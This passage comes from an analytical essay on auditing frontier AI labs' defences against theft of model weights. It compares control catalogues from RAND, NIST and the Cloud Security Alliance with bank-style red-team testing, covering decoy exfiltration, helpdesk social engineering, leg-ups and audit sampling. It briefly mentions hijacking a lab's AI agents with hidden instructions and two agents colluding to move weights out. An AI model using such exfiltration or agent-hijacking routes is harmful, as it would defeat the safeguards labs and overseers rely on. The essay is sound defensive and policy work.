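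Two teams can also turn one catalogue entry into quite different requirements. SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run tests. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to weights by having hardware limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Their draft doesn't set the limit, but at one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to get out, even if nobody noticed the theft. The method depends on the model being much larger than the outputs people need from it.

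NIST's January outline applies the same entry to organisations that use predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when machinery will need repair. For these organisations, NIST focuses mostly on attackers who extract information about a model or its training data by interacting with it. It assumes that the impact of exfiltration may be lower during development and training. That may be fair for a company forecasting repairs, but it would be a bad assumption at a frontier lab, where the training cluster produces the weights. A board therefore learns little from hearing that a lab follows SP 800-53 unless it also knows which overlay the lab uses and which threats that overlay is meant to address.

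### What a lab could use now

The most complete proposal for weights is RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026. It proposes 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, about a quarter of the number of entries in that catalogue, to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insider threats. The controls address 31 "high-feasibility" attack vectors. The 2024 study had 38, and the label suggests that RAND left out those that these attackers would find very hard. RAND designed the controls for a lab to implement step by step in six to 12 months.

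Its target suits a first audit standard quite well. If the press report about OpenAI and Anthropic is right, both companies could meet a standard set at SL3. Such a standard would not keep out a determined state agency.

The only detailed draft for security level 5 (SL5) is the SL5 Standard, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but cautions that this does not mean they endorse the whole document.

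The draft has 43 controls in 10 families. It looks shorter than the SL3 set, though it is meant to stop much stronger attackers, because Thiergart and colleagues include only measures that a lab must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings, chips and the capacity to vet staff. They say that many other controls are necessary, including most of those in existing high-security baselines, so an auditor who found all 43 in place could not conclude that the lab was at SL5. They plan to build the full version on the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information.

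The 43 controls also vary in how much they add. The ones on accelerators and Weight Enclaves are specific to AI and quite demanding. Ten others, mostly about suppliers, begin with an instruction to apply NIST's general supply chain guidance, then add a sentence or two of explanation. This is reasonable in a document meant to show only what is new, but an auditor would have to work from several publications.

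NIST, a government body, has published less so far. It plans five documents: an overview and volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The January outline describes the predictive AI volume, with sample text for 11 controls and a list of nearly fifty more that the volume might include. NIST intended to publish drafts of the overview and this volume for comment between April and June 2026. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed a concept paper and the outline but no public draft. NIST renamed the project that day to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence".

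Labs would need the developers' volume most. It starts from SP 800-218A, a NIST publication on secure software development for generative AI and for foundation models that could be dangerous if misused. NIST says it identifies which parts of a model are critical for security and sets out good practices for securing them. The new volume would connect those practices to controls in SP 800-53, so that a lab could build on procedures it already has. For now, auditors would have to make that connection themselves, and they might make it differently from one another.

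The outline's sample wording would also need to be firmer for an audit. NIST extends "least privilege", the principle that nobody should have more access than their work requires, from people to models, AI agents and training pipelines. This is useful because software can also reach the weights. But NIST tells organisations to "consider" giving each pipeline its own identity, so a lab that considered it and decided against it would have complied. The Forum's recommendations are hard to enforce for the same reason.

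NIST prepared the outline for a workshop on its Cyber AI Profile, a separate draft that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Such a profile describes the results an organisation should achieve and mostly leaves the choice of controls open. It could help a board set goals, but the overlays are the part of NIST's work that would give an auditor controls to test.

For the audit itself, there is more detail in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The Alliance is an industry body, and its AI Controls Matrix is a control catalogue written for AI services. The guidelines tell an auditor how to examine companies that develop, train and distribute models. For the control on secure development, the auditor works roughly like this:

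1. Interview the people who lead model development and the engineers who apply the security rules.
2. Read the policies and check that someone approved them and reviews them every year.
3. Obtain an inventory of every model that the company developed or changed during the audit period, and compare it with training logs and deployment records to see whether anything is missing.
4. Pick a representative sample of models and look for evidence that staff followed the policies, such as records of security tests and repaired flaws.
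5. Check that the company signs model weights and checkpoints, keeps track of their versions and validates them before deployment.

Short lists tend to lack the third step. A sample is only fair if the auditor knows what it was drawn from, and a company might leave a badly protected model off the list it provides. Existing certificates have a similar problem, so under the guidelines the auditor should confirm that a provider's independent audits cover its training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. This check would reveal whether a clean SOC 2 report had left out the training cluster.

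The fifth step is less useful for protecting weights than it seems, because a digital signature shows whether somebody has altered a file but doesn't stop a thief from copying the file and using it. The inventory also lists only models, while investigators of a theft would need to count the copies of each model. An auditor could adapt the procedure by comparing a list of weight files with storage and backup records. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines also cover topics such as bias, privacy and the model's outputs, so a lab could spend a great deal of effort on parts of the Matrix that have nothing to do with theft.

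Together, the documents leave a lab with these options:

| Document | What it is for | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 controls | Stopping crime syndicates and insiders from stealing weights | Proposed in August 2026, 262 controls |
| SL5 Standard | Stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states | Version 0.1, March 2026, 43 controls that need early planning |
| NIST's AI overlays | Securing several kinds of AI system, with a volume for developers | Concept paper and one outline; no public draft listed on 20 October 2026 |
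| SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI and foundation models | Published, but as practices to be linked to SP 800-53 |
| AI Controls Matrix | Security and wider governance of AI services | Version 1.1, with auditing guidelines from June 2026 |

### What changed after 2024

In 2024, RAND presented its safeguards for each security level as preliminary benchmarks for roughly achieving that level, and warned that they were not a compliance regime. By August 2026, it was proposing a "standardized framework" for SL3. This raises the question of whether RAND learned something that justifies the stronger label.

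The clearest change from the 2024 benchmarks is that the SL3 controls come from a catalogue assessors know, so a lab can give them to an auditor with less explanation. This addresses part of RAND's original worry about judging real systems against its lists.

RAND also studied how such a list might be enforced. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and sketched three that might suit AI developers. They found that a working regime needs an institution to lead it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. They expected the requirements for the strictest of their three regimes to draw on NIST standards, if NIST developed them. No such regime can work until someone writes the requirements, and the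 SL3 set is a serious attempt to do so.

But it supplies only one of the four things on that list, so RAND's 2024 caveat is still partly true. Without an assessor or an enforcer, 262 controls are not a compliance regime. RAND also has not moved to firm requirements everywhere. In their 2026 study of research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework conditional rather than prescriptive. It describes the protection an idea would probably need against a given attacker and lets the organisation decide which ideas deserve it. A lab that wants to call itself secure could use that freedom to decide that very little needs protecting.

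The new form also doesn't show that the controls would stop a thief. As the entry on backups shows, a control can have a NIST number, precise wording and an established test, and still do little against the attack it is matched to.

### Cost and delay

If RAND's estimates are right, a long catalogue might not take labs any longer to implement than a short list. In 2024, RAND thought that labs could achieve its seven priority measures within a year, and in 2026 it estimated six to 12 months for the 262 controls of SL3. Critics usually object that long catalogues take too long and cost too much, and these estimates cast some doubt on the objection about time.

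That is possible because the number of items is a poor guide to the work involved. Writing an access policy may take a few days, while fitting confidential computing to an entire training cluster may take most of a year, and each counts as one item. The comparison somewhat favours the long list, though. The seven measures include some harder work, since confidential computing belongs to SL4 in RAND's scheme, and labs may have made progress in the two years between the estimates. Both figures are also forecasts, and a lab's engineers might well find that the last fifty controls take as long as the first two hundred.

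A lab can benefit before it has implemented every control, since RAND intends the SL3 controls for gradual adoption. But if the lab chooses the order, it may start with the easiest ones. Ranking the controls in the overlay, which FedRAMP's scoring could do, would remove much of that discretion. The first ten or so would serve as a short list, except that everyone could see which controls came next.

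A lab defending against the strongest attackers can lose more time by waiting for a simple list of controls than by starting on a complicated one. Chip designers have to build security features into an accelerator before the design goes to the factory, so a lab that asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation, which can take years. Thiergart and colleagues chose their 43 controls because of such delays. A board that reviews eight items every quarter could easily miss a decision it needed to make three years earlier.

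The heavier burden may fall on research. Inside a Weight Enclave, the SL5 draft bans interactive coding environments, which let researchers change a few lines and immediately see the result. Staff would have to test and sign all code before it ran there. To limit the disruption, the draft allows rapid experiments elsewhere on the protected network, away from the weights. Its rule on moving data is harder to work with. Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly over a network, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they are asking for evidence or ideas that would let them change the rule. A lab whose competitors trained across several sites would have a strong reason to refuse to follow it.

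Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. In their comparison, government-enforced standards provide the most security but place the heaviest burden on industry. They recommend proportionality, with requirements fitted to a firm's risk and capacity. Security levels already allow for this. A small company whose models are well behind the frontier doesn't need SL5 buildings, though it would be hard to justify stopping at SL2 for a lab that is close to automating its own research.

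The time that official catalogues take to write is harder to defend. NIST expects to finish its AI overlays in 2027 if it has the resources, and the overlay for developers is fourth in the planned order of release. The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to have minimum standards by the end of January 2027, long before that overlay is likely to be ready. If they want a catalogue by then, they will have to adopt RAND's or write their own. Someone would still have to show that either catalogue was suitable as audit criteria.

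Catalogues also go out of date. RAND's 31 attack vectors are routes that people had identified by August 2026, and attackers may find others during the six to 12 months that a lab spends on the controls. RAND can add a new vector once it hears of it, but a lab that wants to find new vectors before attackers do has to pay someone to search for them.

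## The case for testing defences instead of checking lists

People who favour testing want the core of the audit to be a search for ways past the lab's defences. An auditor who ticks off a control has confirmed that the lab has a rule and enforces it, but not that the rule would stop a thief. The most direct way to find that out is to have someone try to get past it.

Suppose a lab requires a physical security key for every login to the servers that hold its weights. An auditor samples fifty accounts, finds a key registered to each, and passes the control. A tester instead phones the helpdesk, claims to be a researcher who lost her key, and gets a temporary code. The code lets the tester into the servers, even though the lab has enforced its policy on every account.

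Critics of graded security levels argue that such schemes confuse security with enforcing a policy. Even perfect enforcement only makes a lab as safe as the policy, and nobody knows how to write a perfect one. RAND's levels partly avoid this problem, because RAND defines SL3 by the attacker it should stop. But an auditor working from the 262 controls can only confirm that they are in place, so "SL3" could come to mean only that a lab has the controls. Labs may also find a requirement too expensive, install something weaker and call it equivalent. The substitute might pass a checklist audit, but a team of attackers would probably find the difference.

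Lists also fall behind the systems they describe. In the weeks after an audit, a lab may open a new cluster, move a model to another cloud provider or give its AI agents more permissions. Testers can attack whatever the lab is running that day. But their findings also go out of date, so a standard based on testing needs some way to account for later changes.

### Auditing a whole lab

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with deep access to confidential information verify labs' claims about safety and security. Written standards would still have a role, because the auditors would also judge each lab against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. But the auditors would choose their own methods and follow up problems as they found them, and Brundage and colleagues warn against letting the process become a "checkbox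 exercise".

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Information security failures include sabotage and the theft of weights, research and customer data.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole company, because they can be right about one part and wrong about the overall risk. They describe four ways this happens, and all of them apply to theft:

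- The auditor examines the flagship model, while a custom version sits in a customer's data centre.
- The lab changes its settings after the audit.
- Each component is safe alone but not in combination. For example, one AI agent may read the weights and another may send files outside, and the two can exchange data.
- The public service has strong logins and monitoring, but the storage behind it is exposed.

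They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far people can rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface; written statements; some interviews | No glaring problems in the system examined | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
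| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to models' internals; samples of logs; past incidents; interviews across the company | Practice matches policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; any system, process or decision | The findings are highly likely to be true of the company | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised chips |
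| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; several independent teams | The findings hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

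Assurance levels measure the auditor's confidence, while RAND's security levels measure the lab's defences. An auditor could be very confident that a lab's security is poor, so a board would need both scales, for example an AAL-2 opinion that the lab meets SL3.

The lower assurance levels offer less against weight theft than the table suggests. Much of the work at AAL-1 is testing what a model can do, and the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 audit should catch basic failures of security controls, but auditors directly verify everything important in a lab's security arrangements only at AAL-3. Until then, a lab would depend on specialist penetration testers, already an established profession. Brundage and colleagues insist that the lead auditor see the testers' findings even if the lab hires them separately, because each might otherwise assume that the other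 had checked something.

Auditors would match the frequency of checks to the speed of change so that their conclusions stay current. They would examine a lab's overall security once or twice a year, review events such as training runs and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Certificates would state the conditions on which they depend and lapse or drop a grade when those conditions no longer hold. For instance, if a certificate covered weights stored in two clusters, opening a third would suspend it until someone had reviewed the change. This would solve much of the problem of stale audits, but the industry has not yet agreed on how big a change must be to trigger a review.

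An auditor with deep access to every model is a good target for a spy. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on site or on secured devices, and dividing sensitive information between teams. Software can also let an outsider run tests without seeing the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this inside protected areas of Nvidia chips, but only on small systems that were not in production, so for now a lab that wants a deeper audit has to give more people access to its weights.

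### How banks test their defences

Financial regulators have more experience with realistic attacks. The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. A regulator may request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also volunteer, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides it into four phases:

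1. Initiation, about 6 weeks. The regulator picks the services whose failure could do serious harm, and the bank identifies the systems behind them. They agree on what the attackers should try to do, such as stealing data or interrupting payments. The bank then hires two accredited firms.
2. Threat intelligence, about 10 weeks. One firm studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, exposed servers and weak suppliers. It works out who might attack and writes scenarios with "flags", the targets that the testers must reach. The regulator comments on the scenarios and the draft test plan.
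3. Penetration testing, about 14 weeks. The other firm attacks the bank's live systems.
4. Closure, about 4 weeks. The bank finalises a plan to fix what the testers found, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

Only a small control group at the bank knows about the test, so the security staff have to detect and respond to what looks like a real attack. The control group can halt the test if it might cause damage. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has warned its security staff, left vulnerable systems out of scope or pressed the testers for a good result.

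The European Union has a similar framework, TIBER-EU. Testers work through at least three scenarios over at least 12 weeks, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). If they get stuck, the bank being tested can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the next layer of defence. Afterwards, testers and defenders go through the results together, as TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect* explains.

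The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the EU's significant banks to undergo tests of this kind at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025). The Act has applied since January 2025 and takes precedence over TIBER-EU where the two differ (ECB, 2025).

The results are a good argument for testing. In the 13 tests covered by the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), testers imitating states, organised criminals and malicious insiders used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. Each tactic is one step in an attack, so 469 is not the number of flags they captured. Yet many of the weaknesses they exploited were ordinary. Firms had left systems unpatched, staff had kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks had barely checked who was calling.

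This also gives some support to advocates of short lists, since their lists cover patching and passwords. But important, closely supervised financial firms presumably already had rules about passwords, and it took an attack to show where those rules were failing. The Bank of England also tells firms to check that a repair works and has reduced their exposure. A firm that closes each finding once someone has installed a fix, without checking that it works, is only checking a list again.

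### What a test for weight theft would need

The ECB allows other industries to use TIBER-EU, and a lab could keep most of the procedure but would need to change the target. Stealing real weights would create the kind of copy the lab is trying to prevent, so the control group could plant a decoy file as large as a real checkpoint, with the same encryption, permissions and monitoring. The testers would succeed if they got the file out of the building or off the network. The security staff must not know that it is a decoy.

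The scenarios should cover more than one of the environments where labs keep weights. In one scenario, a criminal group might trick an employee into revealing a password and then look for a forgotten checkpoint. In another, a researcher with normal access would try to take the weights home. A third could start at a supplier. TIBER-EU also permits one scenario not based on known attacks, which would suit a new method such as hijacking a lab's AI agents with hidden instructions.

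Giving testers a leg-up would be particularly useful. A state may spend years recruiting a lab employee, which commercial testers have neither the time nor the legal right to do. The lab could instead give testers a researcher's login on the first day and see how close they get to the weights. This would also show how much of the lab's security depends on keeping outsiders out.

Running tests for as long as banks do would also help. Copying a large model slowly enough to stay under an outbound limit like the one in the SL5 draft could take more than three weeks. A two-week contract would be too short to attempt the whole theft, but 12 weeks would give testers time to try it and see whether anyone noticed.

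Other parts of the procedure would be harder to copy:

- Many labs rent computers from cloud providers, who would have to agree to the test and keep it secret from their own security staff.
- The ECB warns that tests on live systems can cause crashes or the loss of data. A lab might have to keep testers away from some machines during an expensive training run, and an attacker would not be so considerate.
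- TIBER-EU's usual gap of three years is too long for a lab that may train several generations of models in that time. A lab would probably need a full test every year and smaller ones after major changes.
- A bank's regulator reviews the scenarios and supervises the repairs. Without a similar supervisor, a lab could choose an easy target or leave the findings unfixed.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The agencies would break into buildings, deceive staff, test with insiders' credentials and use zero-day exploits, which target flaws unknown to the software's maker. Labs would have to fix critical findings quickly. Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot replicate some of the techniques that states use. If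 that is true, only a government could properly test a lab's claim to be at SL4 or SL5.

### Building a data centre with less to trust

Another way to make testing easier is to give attackers less to work with. An ordinary data centre runs an enormous amount of software, and an auditor has to trust most of it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that do nothing except run trained models, with as few features as possible. The design has three main elements:

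- Strict partitioning separates the parts of the system, so that someone who breaks into the part that receives questions does not automatically reach the weights.
- Data diodes are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. One kind has a transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other. Malware on the receiving side can't send anything back along that link, whatever it does to the software.
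- Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a component behaves as its specification requires. RAND applies it to the protocols that pass data between partitions.

To trust a firewall, an auditor has to check its settings and assume that its software has no serious flaw. A data diode needs a physical inspection to confirm that it is genuine, faces the right way and has no second cable running around it. The facility still has to send out the model's answers, and the auditor can concentrate on the few routes that carry them.

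The complaint about enforcement and security also applies in part to formal verification, which proves only that a component follows its specification. If the specification allows answers to contain arbitrary data, a compromised program could hide pieces of the weights in them, and the proof would still be correct. Someone has to decide what the specification should forbid. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts from the loss that a state attacker could cause and derives concrete plans and assurances from it. Comer and Young caution that accurate refinement requires subject-matter experts, so even this careful method depends on somebody's judgement.

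An auditor must also know that the builders followed the design and that nobody has changed the data centre since. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes linking attestations from hardware components, which are evidence of what is installed and running, with tamper-evident cameras and access logs. Outsiders could then check the state of a data centre without relying entirely on the operator's word.

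RAND acknowledges that its facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which makes them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab that updates its software every week would find such a facility very hard to work with. The design also protects only models that have finished training, so a thief could still copy a checkpoint from the training cluster.

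Within those limits, RAND says that organisations can build these facilities today with proven technologies. This is a big change from 2024, when RAND thought no one could achieve SL5, though the new claim covers a much narrower job than running a whole lab. The claim rests on analysis, as RAND is still urging people to begin detailed design and prototyping. Nevo also recommends small pilot facilities for running models, partly to house any model that turns out after training to need exceptional protection. A prototype would give a red team something to attack before anyone relied on the design.

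### Objections to testing

If testers get the decoy out, the lab can hardly deny that it has a problem. If they fail, the result is much harder to interpret. A team with a one-in-three chance of stealing the file on each independent attempt would still fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time, so a lab with weak defences could easily pass all three tests.

Unlike testers, real attackers can also take months or years to prepare and can ignore the law. CBEST tests may leave out physical attacks, while TIBER-EU allows testers to break into buildings only with consent and safeguards. Leg-ups, which give testers information or access they haven't obtained themselves, make up for some of this, but the lab has to guess what a better attacker would have obtained.

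A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail, and the model certificate in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) attestation guidance only confirms that the organisation took part and that the test followed the framework. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and argues that they should supplement a firm's own testing and automated checks of its controls. That seems right for labs too. An attack can reveal that a control has failed, but testers who have found one way in may never try the others, so auditors still need a good list to decide what else to check.

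Good testers are scarce, too. CBEST providers need accreditation, and the people who lead the attacks must pass examinations. Testers at a lab would also have to understand training clusters and AI agents. Still, commercial testing seems feasible for SL3, because a large security firm could plausibly match the ten-person crime syndicate that RAND envisions at that level.

State operations are harder to test against. On RAND's figures, imitating one standard state operation against each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take about 600 people for a year, and no one could rehearse a billion-dollar operation every quarter. Government teams would have to test selected parts of the defences and give themselves generous head starts. They might also be reluctant to reveal zero-day exploits they want to keep for spying.

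The findings are dangerous because a report on how testers reached the weights would show a thief how to steal them. The Bank of England has firms use a code name for each test and remove technical details before they send reports to the regulator. It then publishes common weaknesses without naming the firms. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest full reports for directors, executives and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else.

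This works less well for labs because there are so few of them. A reader may not be able to tell which of 13 financial firms had the careless helpdesk, but insiders and rivals could often guess which lab did. A safer public statement might name the kind of attacker the testers imitated, the systems they were allowed to attack and the help they received. Once the lab had repaired the serious flaws, it could add whether the testers got the decoy out and whether the repairs withstood a second attempt.

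## Whether a short list can be audited as written

An auditor can rely on testing, paperwork or both, but the final opinion has to compare the lab with written criteria, and accountants may not accept just any list for this purpose. American attestation standards require criteria to have four attributes:

- Relevance: they bear on the subject of the audit.
- Objectivity: they are free from bias.
- Measurability: they allow reasonably consistent measurement, in numbers or in words.
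- Completeness: they leave out nothing likely to change the decisions of the people who use the report.

The international assurance standard, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Neutrality is much the same as objectivity. Reliability is close to measurability, since ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that reliable criteria let similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results.

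The American list does not include understandability as a separate item. Under ICAEW's definition, understandable criteria must leave no room for significantly different interpretations. A one-line instruction usually leaves plenty, even if any director can follow it, as with an instruction to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. ICAEW also rules out "vague descriptions of expectations".

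The SOC 2 criteria automatically count as suitable because an AICPA committee with official status issued them after public comment. RAND's seven priority measures have no such status, so an auditor would have to judge whether they are suitable. RAND offered its 2024 work only as guidelines, but a board could easily adopt the measures as written. Its auditor would then face the problems in this table. A measure loses marks for objectivity if the lab can choose what a key word means.

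| Measure | Relevant? | Objective? | Measurable? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralise all copies on a limited number of systems | Yes | Partly: the lab decides how many is "limited" | Partly: an auditor can count systems, once someone has found the copies | No: unclear whether partial or compressed copies count |
| Reduce the number of people with authorisation | Yes | No: the result depends on how many the lab started with | Partly: a head count needs a definition of access | No: omits software accounts and people who can authorise themselves |
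| Harden interfaces against copying | Yes | No: the lab decides what is hard enough | No: sets no limit on what may leave | No: omits interfaces the lab has forgotten |
| Engage outside testers | Yes, though a test closes no gaps itself | Partly: the lab can pick an easy target | Yes: a test either took place or did not | No: the lab need not fix anything |
| Invest in defence in depth | Yes | No: the lab decides what counts as a layer | Only as spending | No: the layers need not be independent |
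| Run an insider-threat programme | Yes | Partly: the lab chooses whom to watch | Only whether a programme exists | No: unclear whether it covers contractors |
| Adopt confidential computing | Yes | Mostly: the hardware can supply evidence | Mostly: each machine either uses it or does not | No: covers only weights in use, on unspecified machines |

The list does well on relevance, since every item would make theft harder or help a lab find its weak points. The items do worst on completeness, and the list as a whole is also incomplete because it leaves out patching and passwords.

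Making the items measurable is easier, and RAND (2024) had already done this for some of them in the detailed benchmarks behind its security levels. Those benchmarks define defence in depth as two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An auditor can count layers, although two auditors might still disagree about whether the layers are independent.

The benchmarks also set numerical limits for hardened interfaces, but the limits conflict. In one arrangement RAND suggests, approved researchers may run any code on the weights as long as the total output stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher and, as an example, a cap of 50 accounts. One researcher's quota would come to 12 gigabytes a year, already over the 10-gigabyte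 limit, and 50 quotas would come to 600. These are examples in a guide, and a security team could choose sensibly among them. But an auditor who received both limits as criteria wouldn't know which one the lab had to meet.

### From one line to seventeen

RAND's measure on reducing the number of authorised people looks like the easiest of the seven to audit, because it seems to require only counting. For example, a lab might have cut the group that can open its weight files from 150 people to 60 over the past year. One auditor compares the old and new membership lists and passes the lab.

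A second auditor asks who else could access the files. She finds 40 administrators who can add themselves to the group and 80 engineers who can change the code on the weight servers without anyone's approval, which brings her total to 180. The lab has no record of how many such administrators and engineers it had a year ago, so she cannot tell whether the number has gone down and refuses to pass the lab.

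Neither auditor has made a mistake, because the measure doesn't define authorisation. RAND's benchmarks give the second auditor some support. Their definition of "sensitive interactions" covers direct access to the weights as well as code that can access them and any code or settings that affect the system's security.

Even if the auditors agreed on the count, the word "reduce" would be a problem. A lab that cut access from 2,000 people to 1,500 would comply, while a lab that had always limited it to 15 would not. The number of people who still have access matters more than the change, and RAND's experts disagreed about what that number should be. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the lab cut the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. For SL3, RAND set separate limits for three kinds of access.

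Here is one way to rewrite the measure as a control an auditor could test. The three limits on people, the ban on third-party services, and the principle that permissions should need periodic renewal come from RAND, but the exact renewal periods are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Definition | People have access if they can copy the weights, work on them directly or run their own code on them, or if they could give themselves any of these abilities without another person's approval. (1) The lab keeps a register of everyone with access. (2) The register also counts anyone who controls a software account or AI agent with access. |
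| Population | (3) The register covers employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. (4) It covers every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, backups and compressed copies. |
| Limit | (5) At most 20 people can copy the weights. (6) At most 50 can work on them directly, and only on an isolated network. (7) At most 100 can run their own code on them through an interface that limits output. (8) No third-party service has access. |
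| Period | (9) The limits held on every day of the 12 months under audit. (10) Every permission expired after 30 days unless someone renewed it. (11) The lab removed people's access on the day they left or changed jobs. |
| Evidence | (12) Every system that holds weights exported its permissions daily to a store that its administrators cannot alter. (13) The register matches those exports. |
| Exceptions | (14) Two people, including the head of security, approved each exception before it began. (15) Each exception ended within 24 hours. (16) Security staff reviewed what the person had done within five working days. (17) The board received a list of all exceptions every quarter. |

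Both auditors would now fail the imaginary lab, because far more than 20 people can copy the weights. They could also tell it how to pass. If the lab required a second person's approval for permission changes and for new code on the weight servers, the 40 administrators and 80 engineers would no longer count toward the total. RAND already expects at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code at SL3, and warns that nobody should be able to bypass the approval, for example by editing the files directly. The lab would still have to stop 40 of the original 60 people from copying the weights. It could move many of them to an interface that limits output.

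One line of RAND's short list has become 17 testable statements. If each of the other six measures also needed 17, the list would have 119. Some would probably need fewer; confidential computing, for example, is already fairly specific. An auditable version would still be many times longer than seven items, but less than half as long as RAND's SL3 set of 262 controls.

### When a sample is not enough

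A large lab may issue thousands of permissions in a year, and auditors normally test a random sample of them. Suppose 5 per cent of the permissions are improper. The chance that a sample of 25 includes none of the improper ones is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent. The auditor would need to sample at least 59 permissions to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Rarer faults are harder to find:

| Fault | Chance that a sample of 25 misses it entirely | Sample needed to cut that chance to 5% or less |
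|---|---|---|
| 10% of permissions are improper | 7% | 29 |
| 5% of permissions are improper | 28% | 59 |
| 1% of permissions are improper | 78% | 299 |
| 1 of 400 routes out of the network is unmonitored | 93.75% | 380 |

The first three rows assume a very large number of permissions, and all four assume that the auditor recognises a fault on sight. In the last row, the sample of 25 has a 6.25 per cent chance (25 in 400) of including the unmonitored route. An auditor would have to check 380 routes for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so it would make sense to check all 400.

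For controls where a single failure could let the weights out, the auditor should check every item instead of a sample. These controls include the limits on who can copy the weights, the monitoring of routes out of the network, and the approvals for full copies. Sampling works well for financial accounts because it gives a good estimate of how common errors are, and small errors usually have to add up before they matter. But a thief needs only one unmonitored route, so a low failure rate in these controls gives little assurance that the weights are secure.

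Checking everything is less work than it sounds, since most of these items are already listed on a computer. A program can compare 400 routes with the monitoring settings about as easily as 25. Sampling still makes sense where a person has to read each record and one lapse would not by itself expose the weights. For example, an auditor could sample staff training records, or the reasons managers gave for renewing permissions.

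A check of every route on the list can still miss a 401st that nobody has listed. To address this, the Australian Signals Directorate expects organisations to run an automated search for devices on their networks at least every fortnight. RAND similarly expects a lab at SL2 either to prevent unauthorised copies of the weights or to search for them regularly. An auditor could test that search by hiding a dummy weight file on the network and checking whether the lab finds it.

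### The long documents behind short lists

The agencies that publish short lists for ordinary organisations have had to write much longer documents so that assessors can use the lists. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2022) came out five years after the Essential Eight. It splits the first item, "patch applications", into at least seven controls at Maturity Level One, the lowest level an organisation can claim. One control requires a daily scan for missing updates in online services. Another requires the organisation to fix a flaw in those services within 48 hours of an update's release if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists, and a third allows two weeks for less serious flaws. The assessor checks whether the organisation met these deadlines by comparing release dates with installation dates.

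The maturity levels therefore supply the limits and periods that a two-word item lacks. The Australian Signals Directorate also grades evidence, and its four grades would suit a lab well:

| Grade | What the assessor does | Example for the limit on copying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Simulates the activity that the control should stop | Tries to copy a dummy weight file from an account without permission |
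| Good | Inspects the settings in the system itself | Opens the permissions page on the storage server |
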